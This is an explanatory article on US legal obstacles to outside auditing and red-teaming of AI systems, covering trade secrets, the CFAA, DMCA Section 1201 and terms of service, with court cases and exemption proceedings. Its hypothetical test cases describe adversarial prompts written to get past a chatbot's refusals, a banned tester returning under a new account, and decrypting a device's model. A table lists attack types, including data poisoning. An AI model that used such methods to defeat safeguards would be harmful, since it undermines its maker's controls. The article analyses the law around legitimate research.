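# Legal barriers to independent research and auditing of AI systems

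## What outside researchers do, and what stands in their way

Independent research on AI systems is testing by people whom a system's owner neither employs nor directs. University scientists, journalists, security specialists and hobbyists all do it. Some carry out audits, which are systematic tests of whether a system meets a stated standard, such as treating people of different races equally. Others do red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. Companies also pay people to do this work, but in the United States, people who test a system uninvited can break an anti-hacking law, a copyright law, a contract, or all three.

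The legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) that owners of proprietary systems have "inadequate incentives to open them up to scrutiny", and that accountability in many settings requires outside analysis. A criminal defendant may want to contest a score that predicts new crimes, for instance, or a third party may want to check a manufacturer's safety claims. Calo listed three "actual or perceived" barriers to such work: trade secret law; the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking; and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

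Calo's essay surveys open questions, and here it reports a recommendation more than it makes one. For the two statutes, it cites two reports from 2016. One came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project whose first expert panel included Calo. The panel asked governments to remove "perceived and actual impediments" for people who study whether AI systems are fair and secure, and how they affect privacy and society. The project republished the panel's text as AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* (2021). The panel objected that, on some readings of the two statutes, it is unclear whether academics and journalists may reverse engineer a proprietary system, meaning work out how it functions by probing it or taking it apart. A later summary of the report, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018),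 goes further, saying that AI systems themselves should be "open or amenable to reverse engineering". That would put a duty on the systems' owners, while the panel only recommended removing a threat to researchers.

The other report came from AI Now, a research initiative on the social effects of AI. Boing Boing's *The AI Now Report* (2016) quotes its argument that researchers "must be clearly allowed to test systems" in many domains and by many methods, and its warning that the CFAA and the DMCA threaten to limit or prohibit such work.

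Calo's list leaves out terms of service, the contract a company sets for anyone who uses its website or product. Others had already raised them. *Reform the CFAA* (2016), a proposal on mathbabe, the blog of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, called for CFAA exceptions for audits in the public interest. It also asked scholarly associations to stop treating a company's rules as the final authority on research ethics. Under the proposal, associations would instead apply to those rules the risk-benefit approach of the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles for US research on human subjects, and accept that an ethical researcher will sometimes disobey a platform. For people who study chatbots, terms of service may matter more than anything on Calo's list, since a company can close an account without invoking a statute.

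### Refusing access: trade secrets and *State v. Loomis*

Trade secret law mainly helps owners refuse access to their systems, while the CFAA and the DMCA create legal risk for people who study a system without permission. These problems need different remedies, because a promise not to sue researchers doesn't give them a right to see source code, and a defendant's right to see source code doesn't protect a professor who probes a website.

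A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The way a scoring program weighs its inputs can qualify. The law punishes people who steal such secrets, but the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means". Someone who learns about a lawfully bought product by testing it therefore has less to fear from this law than from the other two on Calo's list. But trade secrecy lets the owner decline to explain how the program works, even in a criminal court.

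Calo's example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included results from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten on each of three scales. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

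Northpointe regards COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how the program weighs factors or computes scores. Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, because nobody can verify a score without knowing how the program arrives at it. His expert witness added that the judge did not know what population the program had compared him with, or even whether it came from Wisconsin. Precedent supported Loomis, as earlier courts had held that a defendant must have a chance to see and answer the material in a sentencing report.

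The Wisconsin Supreme Court found the comparison with those cases imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions with their answers, including that Loomis had twelve earlier arrests. He could check each answer and argue that other information proved the scores wrong. But he could not dispute how the program calculated the scores from the answers, because he had no way to find out how heavily it weighted each one, such as the number of arrests.

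The justices did put limits on the scores. A judge may not treat one as the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about four things:

- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to keep the method secret.
- Nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's own population.
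- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

A warning of this sort tells a judge to be careful. It does not help a defendant find an error.

Access to such tools has improved unevenly since *Loomis* was decided. At the time, courts commonly refused it. According to the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, state courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington had denied defendants the source code of forensic software on trade-secret grounds. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, whose newspaper article is Calo's source for this barrier, collected similar cases in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*. In one, a defendant facing the death penalty in Pennsylvania could not see the code of the program that had generated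 the critical evidence.

In 2021, by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant could review the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples. The defendant, Pickett, had argued that no independent expert had reviewed the code and that it could contain bugs. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, objected that the code was a trade secret, and the trial judge refused access. The appeals court reversed because a defendant without the code may be unable to present a complete defense, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA Analysis Software* (2021). But the ruling concerns DNA evidence, and a court could still decline to extend it to risk scores at sentencing, where the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply.

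Idaho's legislature has gone further than either court. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) calls the statute the first of its kind in any state. In the text FindLaw publishes, a defendant may review all the calculations and data behind their own score, and neither the builder nor the user of a tool may claim trade secrecy to block discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. The builder's records and validation data must also be open to "public inspection, auditing, and testing", which gives outside researchers access that *Pickett* does not. But the statute's definition of these tools, in LegalFix's *Section 19-1910* (2019), covers only those that inform bail and release before trial, so it excludes sentencing scores like Loomis's.

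A proposed federal rule on AI evidence, Rule 707, would have governed when a court may admit machine output that amounts to expert opinion. It did not directly address a defendant's access to the machine. The committee responsible voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later the committee declined to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years away.

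Secrecy does not stop every audit. The Wisconsin justices cited a study by the news organization ProPublica, whose reporters analyzed data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The reporters did not need the algorithm, only the defendants' scores and a record of what they did afterwards. Much research on AI also relies on outputs, and the pressing question for such research is whether the law lets people collect them.

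### Four consequences for people who test anyway

Terms of service often forbid things that testers need to do, such as registering under a false name, collecting data automatically or trying to get around a safeguard. Breaking these rules carries at least four separate legal risks, and a change in the law can remove one without removing the others.

The most serious legal risk for researchers is criminal prosecution. Only the government can bring charges, and it must prove them beyond reasonable doubt, but a conviction can mean prison. A company can report a researcher and ask for a prosecution, but it cannot order one.

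A policy of restraint at the Department of Justice does not protect researchers from civil suits. A company can sue under the CFAA or the DMCA for money or for a court order to stop the research. It doesn't need a prosecutor to agree, and the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial.

Breach of contract is a separate claim, usually under state law. The company argues only that the researcher accepted the terms and broke them, and need not show anything resembling hacking. Courts generally award the loss that the breach caused, so the company may recover little if the researcher ran only a few hundred test queries. But defending against even a weak claim costs money that a graduate student may not have.

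Account suspension takes the least effort of the four. The company doesn't have to go to court or prove anything, and the researcher can appeal only if the company has set up a way to do so. A ban can end a study of a commercial chatbot that runs only on the company's servers, while losing an account may be just a nuisance if the researcher can buy the product and take it home.

### The chilling effect

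Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful activity because they fear legal trouble. This is why both Calo and the Stanford panel wrote of "perceived" barriers as well as actual ones. If a professor drops a planned audit because a university lawyer says the statute is unclear, the professor and the public lose as much research as if a judge had forbidden it.

The law's deterrent effect on research is hard to measure because it consists of studies that were never done. A low number of prosecutions could mean that the law threatens nobody, or that the threat works so well that hardly anyone tests its limits. The AI100 panel based its recommendation on the ambiguity of the statutes and gave no count of abandoned projects.

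Surveys of researchers could provide better evidence of which projects they dropped or narrowed, and why, though people who feel strongly about the issue are more likely to answer, and some will blame the law for a plan that had other problems. Letters from company lawyers, and the advice of university lawyers and ethics boards, would show what warnings researchers received. The most convincing test would be whether audits of affected systems increase, relative to audits of similar unaffected systems, after a court narrows a statute or a company promises not to pursue good-faith researchers (those who test to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm). Even those results would need careful interpretation, because interest in auditing AI has grown for reasons unrelated to law.

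### Four test cases

Applying the laws to the same facts makes them easier to compare. In each of the four hypothetical cases below, the tester plans to publish the findings and does not intentionally harm anyone.

A professor suspects that a hiring website ranks applicants differently by race. Real applicants differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of race, so the professor creates pairs of fictitious job-seekers with equivalent education and experience, gives them names that employers tend to associate with different races, and records where the site ranks each one. Some recruiters may waste a few minutes on the fictitious candidates. Anyone may register on the site, and the professor bypasses no password, but the fictitious accounts violate the site's terms, which require truthful information and allow one account per person.

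A researcher with a paid chatbot account wants to know whether the system will give dangerous instructions that its maker has trained it to refuse. The researcher writes adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to get past the refusals, and enters them in the same chat window that every customer uses. The prompts don't give the researcher access to other customers' data or the company's internal files, but the terms of service forbid attempts to bypass the product's safeguards.

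The company notices the prompts, bans the researcher, and sends a message withdrawing permission to use the service. The researcher has already reported a flaw and wants to know whether the company has fixed it, so they open a new account with a different email address and run the same prompts again.

An engineer buys a home security camera that recognizes faces and wants to measure whether it makes more mistakes on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones. The camera stores its AI model in encrypted form. The engineer owns the camera, but the manufacturer holds the copyright in the software. The engineer extracts the key from the camera's memory, decrypts the model and runs it on a set of test photographs, without connecting to the manufacturer's servers.

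## Unauthorized access: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The professor and the chatbot researcher both send requests to computers they don't own, so they need to consider the CFAA first. The engineer, who owns the camera and never contacts the manufacturer's servers, faces more risk from copyright law.

### What the statute forbids

Section 1030(a)(2)(C) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code is the provision that most worries researchers. A person violates it by intentionally accessing a "protected computer", either "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtaining information. Most of these elements are easy to prove. A protected computer is any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers practically every machine on the internet, and anyone who reads a web page has obtained information. Liability therefore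 depends mostly on whether the access was authorized.

Congress did not define "without authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Lawyers argued for years about what "entitled" meant.

A first offense can bring a fine and up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. It is ten years for someone with an earlier conviction under the section. Attempts carry the same penalties. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) noted in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* that the Act has no exception for research.

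Victims can also sue for compensation or a court order, but only if the violation had one of five consequences. Four of these, including physical injury and a threat to public safety, are unlikely in an audit. The fifth is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage, so a company might try to reach the threshold by counting the hours its staff spent investigating, even if the researcher broke nothing.

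### How a breach of terms could become a crime

The Justice Department long argued that a computer's owner decides what information users are entitled to obtain. Under this reading, if a website admits only people who follow its terms of service, a user who breaks them has no right to the site's information and "exceeds authorized access" by obtaining it. EFF, a digital rights group, gives the example of a researcher who registers on a job site under a false first name. If the site requires real names, the researcher would have committed a federal crime under the Department's reading.

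Appeals courts disagreed about this reading. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) counted four that applied the law to people who used legitimate access for an improper purpose, and three that applied it only to people who got past a technical barrier. Many of the cases concerned employees who misused an employer's data. Few courts had considered ordinary websites, and most of those decided that breaching a site's terms was not by itself a crime.

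### *Sandvig v. Barr*

In June 2016, four academics and a publisher challenged the government's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, although none of them had been charged. The case, *Sandvig v. Sessions*, is better known as *Sandvig v. Barr*, after William Barr, who was attorney general when it ended.

Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois wanted to know whether real estate websites discriminate by race. First Look Media, the publisher of *The Intercept*, wanted its journalists to be free to investigate websites' business practices. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to test whether race, gender or age affected how LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo ranked job candidates. They would create profiles for fictitious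 job-seekers and post fictitious jobs, state in each that the person or job was not real, and pay any fees. They acknowledged that their false accounts would break the sites' terms.

The plaintiffs made five constitutional claims:

- The provision is so broad that it chills free speech.
- It violates free speech as applied to their own research.
- It interferes with their right to petition the government.
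- It is too vague.
- It lets private companies write criminal law.

On March 30, 2018, Judge John Bates dismissed all of these except Wilson and Mislove's claim that the First Amendment protected their own study. According to the ACLU (2018), which brought the case, Bates also interpreted the Act as not criminalizing most of what the plaintiffs wanted to do. He did think at the time that it prohibited giving a website false information.

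Bates rejected the government's attempt to end the case on the grounds that Wilson and Mislove had no concrete plans and no real reason to fear prosecution. They had funding and an ethics board's approval, and the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section had testified that a prosecution on similar facts, with minimal harm, was not "impossible". The official did not "expect" one, but the department would not rule it out.

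The testimony is mixed evidence of a chilling effect. Mislove said that the risk of exposing students to prosecution weighed heavily on his mind. But the plaintiffs testified that they did not personally fear prosecution and had done similar research before. Bates held that the legal test is whether a credible threat of prosecution exists, regardless of how the plaintiffs feel.

#### The opinion of March 27, 2020

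Bates first reasoned that the phrase "without authorization" makes sense only where people ordinarily need permission, so the internet must have public areas, which anyone may enter, and private ones. The law's history supported this, since a 1984 House report had compared the crime to "breaking and entering".

Bates then had to decide what kind of barrier makes an area private. The government argued that a notice on a homepage was enough, even one with a single condition. Bates rejected this for three reasons. First, terms of service are long, dense, changeable and often hidden in fine print, so they do not give people fair warning of what is criminal. Second, enforcing them with criminal law would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". Third, courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor and prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem.

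Bates concluded that a person acts without authorization only by bypassing an "authentication gate", a term from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Such a gate, typically a password, checks that the user is the person with a right to the information. Wilson and Mislove would not bypass such a gate, because they would log in with the usernames and passwords of accounts they had created and pay any fee a site charged.

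Bates held, for much the same reasons, that breaking a public website's terms does not meet the definition of "exceeds authorized access" either, though he took no side in the appeals courts' dispute over employees. The planned study was therefore not a crime.

#### What the researchers won

Bates then dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. Wilson and Mislove had asked for First Amendment protection from prosecution, which they did not need if their study was legal. They got no order against the government, but they did get a published opinion that their research plan was lawful, which any prosecutor who charged them would have to argue against.

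Bates did not decide whether the First Amendment protects research with false accounts, because judges normally avoid constitutional questions when they can settle a case on other grounds. This makes the victory less secure, since Congress could rewrite the CFAA to cover false accounts. A First Amendment ruling would have limited Congress too. Other courts may find the opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it because it came from a federal district court.

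Bates did not decide whether researchers would break the law by using a real business's information to enter a private part of a site, as Wilson had once done on CareerBuilder. He also left open whether a cease-and-desist letter, in which a company orders someone to stop, would make further visits unauthorized. In *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman warned that the researchers could still face claims for breach of contract and trespass. He said he would not have volunteered for the team without the websites' cooperation.

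### *Van Buren* and the closed gate

The Supreme Court considered the phrase "exceeds authorized access" a year later, in a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, used his valid access to a police database to look up information for a paying buyer who was part of an FBI sting. A jury convicted him and an appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed it 6–3 on June 3, 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *Van Buren v. United States*, 2021).

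Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion made liability depend on a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning whether a person can or cannot enter a computer system or particular areas within it, such as files, folders or databases. "Without authorization" covers outsiders who have no permission to enter the system, and "exceeds authorized access" covers insiders who enter an area that is closed to them. The database was open to Van Buren, so he did not exceed authorized access, even though he used it for a bad reason. According to SCOTUSblog, Barrett also found this reading more consistent because the government's version would have applied limits on a user's purpose to only one of the two phrases.

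In footnote 8, the Court declined to decide whether only technical limits close a gate, or also "limits contained in contracts or policies". The security expert Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, objected that the footnote makes no sense, since Van Buren had broken a policy and the Court had ruled in his favor. Orin Kerr, who had urged the justices to count only technical limits, suggests in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) that they settled the principle that the CFAA is a law against trespass and left lower courts to work out which barriers count. He finds a hint in footnote 9, where the Court connects authorization with checking a user's credentials.

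The ACLU's *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* goes further, saying that breaking terms of service is clearly not enough for liability. That is the most natural reading of the result, but footnote 8 prevents it from being a holding. A website could still argue that some terms close a gate, such as a rule barring a particular person entirely, rather than a rule about how visitors behave.

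### *hiQ v. LinkedIn*

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs tested the law on public web pages. hiQ, a data analytics company, used automated software to copy profiles that LinkedIn members had made public. LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter in May 2017. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the order in 2019. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Van Buren*, and it reached the same result. Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion, *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), distinguishes computers that are open to everyone from those that require permission. Anyone with a browser can open a public web page, so on this view a site's owner cannot use a letter to make one visitor's access unauthorized while everyone else may read the page. But the court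 decided only that hiQ had raised "serious questions", which is enough for a temporary order but much less than a final ruling would require.

hiQ still lost. In October 2022 the trial court ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement clearly and enforceably prohibited both unauthorized copying and fake accounts. The companies settled that December. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment, a permanent ban on copying LinkedIn's data, and an order to destroy its code and what it had collected.

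hiQ also conceded that LinkedIn could establish civil liability under the CFAA, partly because hiQ had used fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. That sounds ominous for anyone planning an audit with invented profiles. But ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the concession is an agreement between two companies and sets no precedent. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say* adds that LinkedIn won its rulings on contract and unfair competition, and had not even asked for one on its own CFAA claims. Farella represented hiQ, so it has a reason to play down the defeat, though the terms of the settlement are consistent with its account.

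### The Justice Department's policy, and state law

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself justify federal charges, which is close to the promise it had refused to give Wilson and Mislove.

The policy guides federal prosecutors' discretion but does not change the statute, and a later attorney general can withdraw it. Its protection for good-faith testing covers security research, which usually means looking for flaws that an attacker could exploit, so a test of whether a chatbot gives racist advice may not qualify.

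HackerOne, which runs programs that reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the existing language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department had given no further guidance by January 2026, according to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, and HackerOne has meanwhile offered companies a safe harbor of its own. Congress has not filled the gap either. The latest amendment listed in the U.S. Code, from October 2020, extended the Act to voting systems but added no protection for researchers.

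States have their own hacking laws, which neither *Van Buren* nor the federal policy controls. A state court may interpret its statute more broadly than the Supreme Court interprets the CFAA, and local prosecutors do not report to the U.S. attorney general. In its settlement with LinkedIn, hiQ conceded civil liability under both the CFAA and California's computer crime law, section 502 of the state's Penal Code.

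### Is tricking a model hacking?

These cases all concern access to a computer. Researchers who study weaknesses in AI models often have permission to use the system, but give it inputs that make it behave in ways its maker did not intend. Calo and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the law was unclear on whether this counts as hacking.

Besides unauthorized access, Calo and colleagues considered section 1030(a)(5)(A), which makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorization. "Damage" covers anything that impairs the integrity or availability of a system, its software or its data. Someone who alters a road sign so that a driverless car misreads it has arguably transmitted information that causes harm, but they have not bypassed any security, and the car's computer is working as designed.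 Calo and colleagues also worried that a judge who convicted this person would struggle to acquit someone whose makeup fools a facial recognition camera, since both trick a model through its visual input.

Calo and colleagues' best precedent for leniency is *United States v. Kane* (2015), about a gambler who found that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer, but refused to apply the CFAA because the gambler had not circumvented any security. The decision is unpublished, which limits its weight. Calo and colleagues recommended that Congress exempt research into the resilience of AI, and warned that the threat of a lawsuit alone could stop some of this research.

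Siva Kumar and colleagues analyzed each type of attack under the two readings of unauthorized access that courts were then using. Their example was a paying customer of an online AI service whose terms ban reverse engineering, copying and disruption.

| Type of attack | Unauthorized access, narrow reading | Unauthorized access, broad reading | Intentional damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an input so that the model misjudges it | No | No | No |
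| Copying a model, or inferring its private training data, from its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Making a model do a task its maker did not intend | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupting the data a model learns from | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model before users download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting flaws in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted a narrow ruling before *Van Buren* was decided. Their paper's narrow column is now the better guide, although footnote 8 leaves doubt about contracts. They expected such a ruling to improve security because companies would have to build technical defenses instead of relying on terms that careful researchers obey but real attackers ignore. However, *Van Buren* did not interpret the damage provision, so the last column still matters, even for a customer fully authorized to use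 the service.

### Three of the test cases

The professor is in the strongest position. The hiring site lets anyone register, and the professor logs in only to accounts created for the study, as Wilson and Mislove planned to do. Bates's reasoning covers this conduct, *Van Buren* supports it, and the Justice Department has said it would not prosecute over fictional accounts alone. The risk would grow if the site sent a cease-and-desist letter or if the professor impersonated a real company to post jobs.

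The chatbot researcher also has permission to use the system, and the adversarial prompts do not open anyone else's files. The model's refusals limit what it will write for anybody, regardless of who is asking, so they fit poorly with a test about whether areas of a computer are closed to a particular person. A prosecutor could still argue that the refusals are a gate, and that the dangerous instructions behind them are information the user is not entitled to obtain.

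The damage provision is harder to dismiss. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that making a model do a task its maker did not intend impairs the model's integrity, and a prompt that defeats a refusal arguably does this. But such a prompt probably damages nothing, since the model remains unchanged and other customers get the same service as before. The government would also have to prove that the researcher intended damage.

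The ban greatly increases the researcher's legal risk in the third case. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing to access the site after the owner has explicitly revoked permission can. That rule did not apply to hiQ, at least provisionally, because the profiles it copied were open to everyone. The chatbot, however, requires an account, and its owner has banned the researcher.

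An authentication gate checks whether the user has a right to enter, and this researcher got through by concealing who they were. That weakens any argument that the new password is as valid as the old one because the company gives an account to anyone with an email address. Checking whether the company has fixed a reported flaw might count as good-faith security research under the 2022 policy, if the flaw counts as a security flaw at all. The company could still bring a civil suit, but it would have to show a loss of $5,000.

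## Breaking digital locks: Section 1201 of the DMCA

The engineer in the fourth test case decrypts the AI model stored in a security camera. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 partly to deter piracy, can make that illegal even though the engineer owns the camera.

### What counts as a lock

Section 1201 bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Encryption is the standard example, because reading the work requires a key. Circumvention means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

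Some barriers fall outside this definition. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a printer's block on other companies' cartridges did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. Website owners use robots.txt files to ask automated programs to stay away from parts of a site. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in New York ruled in December 2025 that such a file is not an access control either, because a program can ignore it without getting past anything.

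Courts disagree about whether using a valid password without permission counts as circumventing a digital lock. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York court held that a company that entered a website with someone else's password had not circumvented the lock, because it had used the lock in the normal way. A California court rejected that reasoning in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010). The disagreement matters to a banned researcher who returns with a new account.

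### Liability without infringement

Someone can violate Section 1201 without infringing a copyright. Infringement means copying or otherwise using a work in a way the law reserves to its owner, and fair use is a defense to it. A researcher who copies a program to study its flaws often has a good fair use argument. But Section 1201 bans bypassing a digital lock, whatever the person does next, and courts have generally refused to treat fair use as a defense to doing so.

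Courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to violate Section 1201. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door remotes, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable relationship between the two. The Ninth Circuit declined to follow that decision in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically and evaded Blizzard's detection software. Since the Ninth Circuit covers California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, a cautious researcher should assume that a harmless purpose is no defense.

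A copyright owner can sue for its actual losses or choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. It does not have to show a $5,000 loss, whereas a company suing under the CFAA usually does. Criminal liability is narrower because prosecutors must prove that the person acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which excludes most academic work.

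### The separate ban on tools

Section 1201 also prohibits "trafficking", which includes making circumvention tools and offering them to the public. The ban covers products and services that are designed or marketed mainly for breaking locks, or that have little other commercial use. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that the exemptions the government grants every three years apply only to the act of circumvention. The government has no power to grant exemptions from the tool bans.

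A researcher may have permission to break a lock but no clear right to give colleagues the program that does it. This makes it harder for others to check the result and leaves out researchers who could analyze a decrypted model but not decrypt one themselves.

The law can deter publication, as it did in 2001. A music industry group had invited the public to defeat its experimental watermarks for controlling copying. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded and planned to present a paper on their methods. They withdrew it after the group sent a letter warning of possible action under the DMCA. Months later, after the industry had said it would not sue, they presented the paper at another conference, and no court ever decided whether it was illegal.

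Matthew Green, a cryptographer, and Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, also challenged Section 1201 directly, arguing that it violates the First Amendment on its face. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that argument in 2024.

### The permanent exception for security testing

Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into Section 1201. Subsection (j), on security testing, is the closest to AI research. It lets a person access a computer, system or network to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and it also lets them develop tools for that purpose.

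The exception has three limits. The tester needs authorization from the owner or operator of the computer, so the exception does not protect someone who tests a company's servers uninvited. The testing must not infringe copyright or break another law, including the CFAA. Courts must also consider whether the tester used the results solely to promote the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer. A researcher who plans to warn the public cannot be sure how a judge would weigh that. In a 2017 study of Section 1201, the Copyright Office recommended that Congress consider loosening the exception, but researchers have gotten relief mainly from temporary exemptions.

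### How the government grants temporary exemptions

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which further exemptions to adopt. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, first takes evidence, consults the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and recommends which exemptions to adopt. The Librarian adopted two exemptions in the first round, in 2000. In 2024, the Register recommended more than two dozen.

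Petitioners have to show that the ban on circumvention harms their ability to make lawful uses of a particular class of works, or is likely to do so in the next three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) lists what the government must weigh:

- the availability of copyrighted works for use
- their availability for nonprofit archiving, preservation and education
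- the effect of the ban on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research
- the effect of circumvention on the works' market or value
- any other factor the Librarian considers appropriate

An exemption expires after three years unless someone petitions to renew it. Renewal is usually easy. The petitioner swears that the need continues and that nothing material has changed, and the Office expects one or two paragraphs of explanation to be enough. An opponent who wants to stop a renewal must produce new facts or law that cast doubt on the old evidence. But anyone who wants to change even the wording of an exemption must petition for a new one and prove the case in full. The difference between renewing the security exemption and widening it has been decisive for AI researchers.

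### The security research exemption

The Librarian of Congress first adopted a broad exemption for good-faith security research in 2015. It covered consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles and some medical devices, if the researcher had acquired them lawfully and worked in a "controlled environment". The research also had to comply with every other applicable law. For everything except voting machines, the exemption took effect only after a year, a third of its term.

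In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of devices and the word "controlled", and extended the exemption to computers and networks that a researcher tests with the owner's or operator's permission. In 2021 the Librarian dropped the condition that the research comply with other laws, so a researcher who violates the CFAA no longer automatically loses the copyright exemption. The exemption still gives no defense to a CFAA claim.

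A researcher must now meet these conditions:

- They lawfully acquired the device on which the program runs, or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer or network.
- They break the lock solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability.
- They work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public.
- They use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of such devices or the people who use them.
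- They do not use or keep it in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

Two of these conditions exclude much AI research. A commercial chatbot runs on its maker's servers, so a researcher must get the company's permission before breaking a lock there. And if a model gives worse career advice to women, that is a serious problem but hard to classify as a security flaw.

### The 2024 proposal for AI research

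In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption that would let researchers break locks on generative AI models to study their biases and share what they found. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that advocates legal protection for security research, supported the proposal, which the Copyright Office called Class 4, and argued for a wider exemption.

The proposal expanded to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including testing whether a system discriminates or produces sexually explicit or copyright-infringing material. The wider version matched what red teamers do, but it gave the supporters more to prove.

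In March 2024, academic researchers filed a reply comment arguing that fear of lawsuits and of losing their accounts was discouraging independent testing. Many of them also signed an open letter that month asking AI companies for a safe harbor. The comment was relevant evidence of a chilling effect, but it did not show how much of the fear came from Section 1201, and this gap turned out to be the main weakness of the case.

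Groups representing copyright owners opposed the exemption, arguing that the class was too broad and that its supporters had not identified enough real cases in which the ban on circumvention stopped lawful research. The Office heard both sides at video hearings in April 2024.

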